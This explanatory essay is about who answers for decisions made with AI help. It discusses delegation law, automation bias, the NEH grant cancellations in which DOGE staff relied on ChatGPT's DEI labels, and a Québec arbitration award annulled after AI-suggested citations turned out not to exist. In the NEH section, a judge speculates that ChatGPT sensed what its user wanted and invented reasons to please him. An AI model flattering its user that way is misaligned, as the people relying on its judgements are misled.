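# Institutional accountability for AI-assisted decisions: how courts, laboratories and companies separate recommendation, authority and execution

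## Evidence, recommendation, decision and execution

Institutional accountability for AI-assisted decisions concerns who must answer when an organisation acts on a machine's output. Government agencies, courts, banks, insurers, hospitals, laboratories and companies use software that scores, sorts or advises. A program may rate a defendant's risk of reoffending, or propose that an insurer stop paying for a patient's care. These institutions had rules about advice before they adopted such software. The rules are based on dividing the work into four steps (evidence, recommendation, decision and execution), which different people often perform.

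- Evidence is the facts, measurements or documents on which a recommendation or decision rests.
- A recommendation is a proposed outcome, which has no effect until someone with authority adopts it.
- A decision is the act by which someone with authority makes an outcome binding. Authority is a power that comes from law, from a contract or from an institution's own rules.
- Execution is carrying the decision out: sending the notice, paying the money, releasing the result, changing the system.

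In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide the process slightly differently, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They call these terms a working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy.

A court case without any AI shows the steps. Suppose a city asks a judge to order an apartment building emptied because it thinks the building is unsafe. A structural engineer has measured the cracks in the walls, and her measurements are evidence. She also testifies that nobody should live there until builders have propped up the second floor. That is a recommendation, and no tenant has to leave because of it. The owner's lawyer cross-examines her and calls a second engineer, who disagrees. The judge weighs both engineers' testimony and orders the building emptied by the first of the month. This decision is binding. On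 that day, an officer enforces the order. He has to carry it out even if he thinks the judge was wrong, but he is accountable for how he does it, for example if he clears the wrong building.

The line between evidence and recommendation is less clear than the lines between recommendation, decision and execution. An engineer who calls a wall "unsafe" reports both a measurement and a judgement, because somebody had to choose how much risk is too much. A machine's score also combines measurement and judgement.

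### Why institutions keep the steps apart

The simplest reason to separate these roles is that a second person may catch the first one's mistake. The judge knows less about walls than the engineers do, but he hears from both of them and neither side pays him.

Self-interest is another reason to separate recommendation from decision, and it is central to American law on private advisers. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about a telephone subsidy fund, the U.S. Supreme Court majority compared two older rulings about coal. In 1936 the Court had struck down a statute that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, whose interests were often opposed to theirs. In 1940 it approved a statute under which private parties only made recommendations, which a government agency could approve, disapprove or modify. Interested parties took part in both schemes, but only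 the first gave them the power to make binding decisions.

Separation also leaves a known person to answer for the result. Scholars of public administration often use the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The forum need not be the actor's boss. For example, an appeals court does not employ the judge whose order it reviews.

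Bovens's definition excludes some of what people loosely call accountability. A particular forum must scrutinise the conduct, so publishing documents is not enough by itself. That scrutiny must come after the conduct, which rules out consulting the public beforehand. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be imposed. Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

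On this definition, a computer program can supply material for an account, such as a log or a statement of the factors behind a score. But the actor must be a person or organisation, because nothing a forum does to a program counts as a consequence for the program.

### A power to decide stays where the law put it

Under the old legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate may not delegate"), someone who receives a power to decide may not pass it on without permission. The rationale is that whoever gave the power chose that recipient, not anyone the recipient might pick.

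The rule's modern American form comes from *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, to determine which parts of the established companies' networks their new competitors could use. Because conditions varied by market, the FCC made a provisional national finding and left state regulators to decide where it did not hold. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance of when or whether it would get one.

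The court struck down the arrangement. It held that a federal agency may delegate decisions to its subordinates unless Congress intended otherwise, but may delegate them to outsiders only with affirmative evidence that it has authority to do so. The court reasoned that an agency plainly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but that "lines of accountability may blur" when an outsider decides, and that the outsider might pursue its own aims. The court applied this rule even though the outsiders were state governments rather than private firms. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to a body of law that he had found "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk.

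The same opinion lists three things outsiders may do. An agency can make its own approval conditional on an outsider's if the connection is reasonable. For example, the superintendent of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town first. An agency can also have outsiders gather facts, as when a contractor surveyed treatment centres and the agency kept the final say over certifying them. And it can ask outsiders for advice, provided it makes the final decision itself.

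Execution is easier to delegate than decision. In a brief to the U.S. Supreme Court, the advocacy group CEI said that under common law a person may not delegate a power that calls for discretion or judgement, but may delegate "ministerial" duties, which leave essentially no choice to whoever performs them. The officer at the apartment door is performing a ministerial duty.

Under British law, officials normally exercise a minister's powers under the minister's authority, as the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants* records. Lord Greene gave the reason in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a wartime case about the requisitioning of property: ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person. The minister still answers for what officials do. The limits of this rule are less settled than they once were, and Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* warns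 that a later UK Supreme Court ruling could open a significant number of officials' decisions to challenge.

None of these cases involved a machine, and the judges' categories do not fit one neatly. An agency controls its software much as it controls a subordinate, and can switch it off. But if an outside company built the software and chose the factors it weighs, part of the judgement is the company's, and the risk that worried the D.C. Circuit arises again.

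### The one who decides must hear

Keeping authority with the right person is of little use if that person never considers the case. The best-known American statement of this point is the Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had lowered the maximum charges for agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents challenged the order in fifty suits. The statute required a "full hearing" before such an order. An examiner had taken the testimony and an acting secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. According to the agents, he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence, had not considered their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his own staff without the agents present.

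Chief Justice Hughes stated the rule that "the one who decides must hear." The Secretary had taken responsibility for the order, allegedly without hearing any of the argument. His assistant had heard it but took no responsibility for the order. Hughes said the problem was not delegation itself, and that the case would have raised a different and simpler question if the Secretary had given his assistant both the hearing and the order. Courts treat an official's findings of fact as conclusive because they assume that the official has studied the evidence and reached the findings conscientiously. If he has not, that reason for deferring to him no longer applies.

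Hughes added an exception that makes the rule workable. Assistants may conduct inquiries, an examiner may take evidence, and competent subordinates may sift and analyse it. The parties may argue in writing. The Secretary therefore need not sit through the testimony, but he must himself "consider and appraise" the evidence that justifies his order. Hughes conceded that this duty might be onerous.

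The Court had so far ruled only that the agents must have a chance to prove their claim that the Secretary ignored the evidence. Two years later, in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it held the order void because the agents had not received a full hearing. The litigation over half a million dollars in disputed charges continued, and its last round made the rule much harder to enforce. By then the Secretary had issued a new order, and a trial court had let the agents question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should never have had to answer. It reasoned that nobody may cross-examine a judge on how he reached his judgment, and that an official doing similar work deserves the same respect.

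The official who makes a decision must consider the evidence, but the losing side usually may not ask whether the official did so. This limit is sound because few officials could do their work if they were questioned about every order. However, it means that outsiders may be unable to tell whether an official actually made a decision or merely signed it.

### How the separation becomes empty

Rubber-stamping is formal approval by someone who did not examine the matter or could not have refused. The D.C. Circuit said in 2004 that an agency may not rubber-stamp other people's decisions under the guise of taking their advice, and that vague claims to a final power of review do not make this lawful. Laziness is one cause of rubber-stamping, and a workload that leaves even a diligent official no time to read is another.

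Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the matter calls for. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) reports finding that assistance designed for speed, especially when it gave direct answers, was associated with growing reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article is a short opinion piece without figures, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Experiments with risk scores for judges have measured how people use such advice in more detail. Spatola also cites a Stanford analysis which found that adding an explanation to the output does not automatically help. It helps when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided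 and the user has some reason to check.

If this is right, having a person review a machine's output before it takes effect does not guarantee that the person will check it, and the checking may get worse as the machine improves, because people learn to stop looking after long runs of correct answers.

The same person may then take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes a human operator who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation and harms the operator.

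One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot, which could not work without them, handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They misread the situation and stalled the plane. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, but Elish points to the certification rules, which count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified time to take over. Decades of research had shown that people perform badly in such sudden handovers. Because the autopilot had worked correctly under the rules, the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

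Her other main modern example is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Federal investigators attributed the crash mainly to a failure on her part, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow's Associated Press report, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. Vasquez had a brake pedal, and prosecutors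 accused her of being distracted by her phone, so she had more power to act than a clerk with no right to refuse. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that seldom required her to intervene.

Operators do not always get the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the fault, months of inquiry came before the publicity, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish was writing about public perceptions, mostly in America, not legal liability.

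### Three ways a recommendation comes to bind

Formally, a recommendation has no effect until someone adopts it. In the apartment case, the engineer's advice takes effect when the judge accepts it, and the judge is then as fully responsible for the order as if he had thought of it himself.

A recommendation can also take effect under a rule fixed in advance, as it does with the subsidy fund in the 2025 case. Telephone carriers pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund, 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022. Each quarter, a private non-profit company projects the fund's costs and the carriers' revenues and sends its figures to the FCC. The FCC reviews them, revises them if it needs to, and publishes the percentage. If the FCC makes no further changes within 14 days, the rules treat the percentage as "deemed approved". The challengers argued that the company was in effect setting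 the charge, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) quotes the majority as saying that an agency that "retains decision-making power" may enlist private parties to make recommendations. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can change its numbers.

Some rules have no waiting period. A university that admits every applicant above a certain exam mark makes its decision when it chooses the mark, months before it sees any exam papers. Anyone examining those admissions should therefore question the people who chose the mark, rather than ask whether a clerk reviewed each file.

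Finally, a recommendation can become binding through habit. A reviewer has full power to refuse the machine's recommendation but in practice never does. This is the hardest of the three routes to hold anyone accountable for, because nobody decided that the output should bind. The reviewer can say that he followed the system, and the people who run it can say that a human had the final word. An agency in this position may also have delegated a power without the right to do so.

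A high rate of agreement does not prove that reviewers have stopped checking recommendations. A judge who sides with the same careful engineer ten times in a row may have read all ten reports. The rate has to be read alongside whether reviewers had the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation, which is roughly the test in data-protection law for meaningful human involvement. Spatola suggests testing whether users still detect the system's failures after long exposure to it. An institution could do that by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its reviewers send back.

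## Humanities grants cancelled with the help of ChatGPT

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and universities in the United States received letters cancelling their National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants. The NEH is a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. The letters carried the name of its acting Chair, Michael McDonald. Thirteen months later, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Colleen McMahon, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, found that the decision had been made not by McDonald but by two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office created in 2025 to cut spending. They had used ChatGPT to help justify it.

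### The process Congress set

An application to NEH goes first to a panel of expert reviewers. NEH's staff then make their own recommendation, and the application goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which consists of the Chair and 26 private citizens whom the President appoints. The Council makes a recommendation to the Chair, who decides. By statute the Chair may not approve or refuse an application before receiving the Council's recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long. For grants of $30,000 or less, the Council may let the Chair act first, and the Council then reviews the result.

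The NEH Chair is free to disagree with the Council. Congress set a stricter rule for the National Endowment for the Arts, whose Chair may not approve an application that its council has rejected. NEH's Chairs have accepted the Council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time. Adam Wolfson, a long-serving NEH official who has been acting Chair, testified that they did so because they trusted the peer review.

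Despite that rate, the Chair could refuse a proposal and sometimes did. Several groups of people had examined each one before it reached him, and he knew who they were and how they worked. Wolfson was describing his own agency, and his testimony does not show how long any Chair spent on a file. Some approvals may therefore have been perfunctory, though even those relied on an assessment that someone had made.

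Congress said much less about taking grants back. If a recipient substantially fails to do what the grant was for, the Chair may count that failure against them in future, forbid them to use NEH's name or require a disclaimer. A general federal regulation also lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, but only "to the extent authorized by law". Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cancellations in roughly two decades at NEH, and his examples involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

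### From a spreadsheet to a cancellation list

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed every grant made since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" based on how much it seemed to involve those subjects, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

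On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met McDonald and Wolfson. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words he called "Detection Codes", including "tribal", "immigrants", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot". He had sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The same day, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants with about $322 million still unspent, and wrote that this money "can presumably be clawed back".

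NEH handed over its staff ratings the next day. Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant with a standard prompt that included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

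Nobody had defined the term, so almost any project could relate to it "at all". ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit. It also answered yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for preserving old Boston Pops concert tapes, on the ground that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

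Nobody at DOGE checked these answers against the applications. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had looked at the spreadsheet's description column, the size of each grant and the money left on it. They had not opened the applications or the projects' websites. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

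Fox copied the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings. The resulting lists had about 1,477 grants marked for cancellation and about 40 to be kept, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. By McMahon's count, 1,057 of the cancelled grants carried a DEI label. The rest were cancelled because they dated from the Biden years. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate".

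### Where the authority went

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he no longer wanted to stay on DOGE's side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressed DOGE and that the message was a tactic to hurry McDonald.

In an email on 1 April, McDonald objected to part of the list. He said DOGE should let a grant continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job.

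Congress had given the Chair the authority, but he was now making recommendations to people whose job was to advise him.

| Step | Awarding a grant, as Congress arranged it | Cancelling the grants in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The application, which expert panels review | Short descriptions in a spreadsheet |
| Recommendation | NEH staff, then the Council | Staff ratings, keyword searches and ChatGPT's answers, with McDonald asking DOGE to spare some grants |
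| Decision | The Chair | Fox and Cavanaugh |
| Execution | NEH | Fox, using McDonald's name |

Fox sent the letters from an email account outside NEH. DOGE staff typed the signature, "/s/ Michael McDonald", and McDonald let them use his name. One version of the letter cited the President's agenda and "exceptional circumstances", mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, and gave McDonald as the contact for urgent questions. NEH's director of research programmes wrote that DOGE had terminated the fellowships and that "this was not an agency decision".

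McDonald's position partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, since his name was there to attract complaints about choices he did not control. But he could have withheld his name, which would have forced DOGE to cancel the grants openly or find another signatory.

In his deposition, McDonald maintained that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because of McDonald's email and partly because McDonald could not explain the choices. For example, McDonald had no idea why the list kept a grant for 200 new entries in an encyclopedia of Virginia while cancelling others that also concerned inclusiveness. Asking an official to explain the choices is a practical way to find out who decided, because someone who really chose between hundreds of grants may not remember every file but should be able to state the criteria.

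### Finding the method in the record

A court reviewing an agency's action normally works from the administrative record, which covers everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government compiles this record, and its first version contained 27 documents, all of which NEH had generated. They did not show how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria or that ChatGPT was involved.

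In July 2025 McMahon provisionally blocked the cancellations on free-speech grounds. But she ruled that, on the limited evidence she then had, the grantees had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later she ruled in their favour on that point.

The record changed in between. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that it was incomplete, ordered the government to supplement it and allowed the grantees' lawyers to seek evidence from everyone involved in the decision. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. She found that the government had not made a good-faith search the first time, and that the court had received false assurances that the 27 documents were complete.

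The lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath. Judges are usually reluctant to let the losing side ask officials how they reached a decision, as the Supreme Court's 1941 *Morgan* ruling shows. McMahon relied on a later case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court accepted outside evidence because the agency's record did not reflect how it had really made its decision. In March 2026 the court allowed the plaintiffs to repost videos of the DOGE depositions because they concerned "public officials acting in their official capacities", according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

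Some evidence was permanently lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The scholarly societies asked for sanctions over the lost messages, but McMahon refused. She criticised the government's record-keeping but found no proof that anyone had meant to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, and they had won without it. Fox testified that the real work had gone through email and office phones. If he and Cavanaugh had done that work on Signal instead, the grantees might never have been able to prove who decided to cancel the grants.

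Using ChatGPT made the reasons for the cancellations easier to prove. An official who crosses projects about Black history off a list may leave no record of why, but Fox's spreadsheet had a written reason beside each grant. Ascher (2026) notes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

### Why the court struck the cancellations down

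McMahon held that DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel the grants. An executive body has only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives it, and a presidential order could not supply that authority. Her main precedent was *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from a statute or the Constitution. In any case, Trump's orders only told DOGE teams to advise agency heads. In another lawsuit, the government itself had told the Supreme Court that DOGE was exempt from freedom-of-information requests because its authority was "purely advisory".

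In the NEH case, the government argued that McDonald had made the decision himself. It did not claim that he had delegated his power to DOGE, an argument that would have conflicted with the rule against delegating decision-making power.

The cancellations also violated the First Amendment right to free speech. The government may choose its own message, but when it funds private people to speak for themselves, it may not penalise some of them for their views. McMahon found that NEH grants pay for private speech, because recipients can hold copyright in their work and NEH's terms require a notice that their views are not necessarily the agency's. The government did not dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived relation to DEI.

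The accuracy of ChatGPT's labels made no legal difference. Cancelling a grant because of a view that DOGE believed it expressed was unconstitutional, so the whaling museum had as good a claim as a project that really was about inclusion. McMahon held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration was equally unlawful.

Her third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. A government that classifies by race must show a compelling purpose and a method narrowly fitted to it. Two entries in the spreadsheets amounted to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT counted a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI because it recognised their contributions, but not a programme in which veterans and West Texas residents would discuss war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". Asked why a documentary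 about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, Fox testified, "It's focused on a singular race."

The government replied that it had not classified by protected characteristics, so it needed only a rational reason, such as rewarding merit or reducing waste. McMahon found that nobody at DOGE had compared the merit of any projects, and that a project's focus on a particular race does not indicate whether it wastes money.

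### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

The government also argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the context of each grant. McMahon took this as an attempt to blame the software for any discrimination, and compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the test of whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She held that when the government does this, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

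McMahon's reasoning does not depend on how ChatGPT works and would apply equally to a consultant's report that officials had copied without checking. She did speculate that ChatGPT had sensed what Fox wanted and invented reasons to please him. Nobody tested this, and the answer about the West Texas veterans shows that ChatGPT did not always say yes. The wording of the prompt alone may explain the strange results.

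More careful human review would have solved only part of the problem. If Fox had read every application and corrected ChatGPT's mistakes, the whaling museum might have kept its grant. But he would still have cancelled the grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust. He defended the film's classification under oath, saying that it concerned "marginalized female voices". Review can catch a machine's errors in applying a criterion, but it cannot make an unlawful criterion lawful or give the reviewer authority that the law gave to someone else.

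The court did not forbid agencies to use AI. Its ruling also covered grants that DOGE cancelled without a DEI label, so the cancellations were not unlawful because of ChatGPT's use. A Québec court, by contrast, annulled an arbitration award because it relied on AI. McMahon's order leaves NEH free to cancel grants on "lawful and individualized grounds". Ascher reads the decision as treating language models as tools that agencies may use for tasks such as reviewing research or finding weak points in a draft rule, provided accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. If checking is impractical, he says, the model may be unsuitable for the task.

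### Remedies and the appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to rescind the letters and permanently barred it from cancelling the same grants on similar grounds. The order covers all the affected grantees, not only those who sued. The Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced that the court had reinstated every grant. The order does restore the grants' legal status, but it does not require the government to pay any money immediately. The court awarded no damages, and the plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities. The government therefore had to account for the decision and reverse it, but the ruling imposed no personal penalty on the people who made it.

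The government has appealed. The American Council of Learned Societies filed a separate appeal in August 2025 after McMahon dismissed some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

The government's case is stronger than the spreadsheets might suggest. Voters had just elected a president who promised different priorities, and an administration is entitled to change what it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family-planning services while refusing to fund abortion within the same programme. McMahon distinguished that case because Congress itself had imposed the restriction. Congress had given the NEH nearly the opposite instruction, directing it to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

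The government also argues that the grantees sued in the wrong court. Claims for money under a federal contract belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which generally cannot order officials to undo an unlawful act. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided with the government on this point in other disputes over cancelled grants. In one, Justice Barrett, whose vote was decisive, thought the trial court probably lacked the power to hear challenges to the cancellations themselves. McMahon answered that those cases did not settle constitutional claims, and that she was not ordering anyone to pay. The ruling may be most vulnerable here, because the issue is whether she had the power to hear the case.

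The ruling is also open to a narrower challenge, because the judge decided the case without a trial. She could do that only if there was no genuine dispute about the important facts, and McDonald had sworn that he made the decision. She discounted his testimony because the documents overwhelmingly contradicted it, but an appeals court could decide that it warranted a trial. That would threaten her finding on authority more than her two constitutional findings, since McDonald had no more right than DOGE to discriminate.

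Recent decisions elsewhere have differed. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in a similar case from the University of California. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* reports that the refusal left in place a ruling that, for now, requires NEH and the National Science Foundation to keep funding $59 million in grants. The government had argued that it may favour some viewpoints over others when it acts as a patron, and that the ruling would "hamstring every future administration". The justices gave no view on that argument.

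Other appeals courts have been more receptive to the government. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) reports that one has lifted an injunction against two of Trump's DEI orders. Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*, reports that another seemed doubtful in November that cuts to an Illinois non-profit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination. Neither court's view binds the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews decisions from Manhattan. Chiem (2026), in *DOT Tells 2nd Circ. To Punt NY-NJ Gateway Tunnel Funds Suit*, reported on 3 December that the Second Circuit also has the wrong-court argument before it in another case, over frozen money for a rail tunnel under the Hudson River.

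## An arbitration award annulled for reliance on AI

In April 2026, Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Québec annulled an arbitration award because he concluded that the arbitrator had handed over part of his job to AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*, 2026). An arbitration award is the ruling of a private judge whom both sides of a dispute choose and whose decision they agree to accept as final. Sheehan had little evidence except five footnotes in the award, whereas the scholars who raised a similar issue in challenging the NEH cancellations could question officials under oath. No national court seems to have annulled an award for this reason before, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

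### A claim for C$1.225 million

Centre de Santé Osman provides accommodation for adults under contract with the public health authority, now called Santé Québec. It claimed about C$1.225 million from the authority for August 2019 to July 2022, when it had beds available but no residents and received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under a national agreement with ARIHQ, the association representing such providers, Osman then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. The association sent one in August 2024.

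The two sides chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names in the agreement. He held a half-day hearing on the deadline alone. On 8 August 2025 he dismissed the claim as too late, before anyone had ruled on whether Osman was owed the money.

Osman and the association had argued that Québec law forbids contracts from shortening the normal three-year period for bringing a claim. Jeanniot replied that the 90-day deadline was a condition for using the complaints procedure, which the parties were free to agree to. He cited five authorities for this view.

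| What the award cited | What it cited it for | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand | Legal time limits and contractual deadlines are different things | Nobody could find the article |
| *Ville de Montréal c. Syndicat des cols bleus* (2005) | Clear and reasonable contractual deadlines are valid | No such decision; the reference number belongs to another case |
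| *Groleau et Groupe Pages Jaunes* (2011) | Courts must respect a deadline in a clear, negotiated contract | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| *Tremblay c. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière* (2002) | Such a deadline is not a legal limitation period | No such decision; the number belongs to another case |
| *Arbitrage CHU Ste-Justine* (2018) | An arbitrator once accepted a 30-day contractual limit | Québec's legal information service confirmed that it does not exist |

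Commentators count these differently. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* lists six, adding a real labour tribunal decision that did not support the point. That decision, *Sonin c. Université Concordia*, concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, not by a contract. It does not appear in the passages of the award that Sheehan quotes. Its reference number is nearly the same as the one Jeanniot gave for the invented arbitration award, and Sheehan seems to have found the decision by looking up that number.

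Jeanniot's own reasoning had no other legal support. The award's remaining citations appeared where he was summarising the parties' arguments.

### Why a legal error would not have been enough

A Québec court may annul an arbitration award only on a short, closed list of grounds, which does not include mistakes of law. It may not re-examine the merits, so even a surprising or legally doubtful award stands. People who choose arbitration give up the right to appeal in return for a final decision. Osman's first argument, that the award enforced an illegal deadline, therefore failed. Sheehan added that the Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice clause in a construction contract against the same objection.

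The list does include a failure to follow the applicable arbitration procedure. Santé Québec pointed out that the list does not mention AI. Sheehan agreed, but held that a serious departure from what the parties had agreed can be enough for annulment if it damages the integrity of the process. These parties had agreed on a person and were entitled to expect that person to make the decision.

He gave two more reasons why an arbitrator may not delegate the job. First, writing out reasons helps an arbitrator catch mistakes. The Court of Appeal had observed in an earlier case that anyone who judges for a living knows how often a first impression turns out to be wrong once they try to justify it. Second, an arbitrator must keep deliberations secret. The Court of Appeal had interpreted this duty as a ban on discussing a pending decision with outsiders, so that the award reflects only the arbitrators'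 opinions. Sheehan also cited the principle that the one who decides must hear the case.

Santé Québec argued that only an expert witness could establish that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a fact in a civil case need only be more likely than not, and anyone could look up the reference numbers. Santé Québec also relied on Federal Court challenges involving Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Those challenges had failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made each decision.

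Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. This did not automatically require annulment, so Sheehan also had to weigh the nature of the breach in light of the agreed procedure, whether it harmed the integrity of that procedure, and how far it had affected the award. He found the breach serious and likely to damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. He also found that it had probably influenced the outcome, because a party could reasonably think Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had checked his authorities.

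The finding on the outcome is the most debatable part of the judgment. The construction case that Sheehan cited supports Jeanniot's conclusion, so a careful check might have replaced the five false citations with a real one without changing the conclusion. But another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question, so the answer was not obvious. English law applies a similar test. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a challenger there must show that the tribunal might well have decided differently, and invented citations that did not affect the result might not be enough.

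Sheehan said that other awards with wrong references or AI-drafted passages might survive, for example if AI use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He also left open what would happen on an ordinary appeal, where a court might uphold a legally correct decision despite the way it was made.

He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days and made no order against Jeanniot. Osman won only the chance to argue about the deadline again. Santé Québec lost the award in its favour and had to pay costs, although it had not written any of the award.

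### The arbitrator's reply

Jeanniot responded in a reader's comment under Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a news article about the ruling. He said that he had written the whole award alone, and that the references were suggested to him after his reasoning was complete and only illustrated it. He admitted that he had no formal process for validating them and had trusted the help he had asked for. But he denied that this amounted to delegating the decision, and said his duty of reserve had prevented him from correcting the record in court. Mayer Brown report that he also told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that the help came from a legal AI tool.

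If this is true, Jeanniot made the decision himself, and the AI supplied false support for it. He would have been negligent in putting his name to five authorities that he had not read, but he would not have delegated his judgement of the case. His account would also weaken the finding that the breach affected the result.

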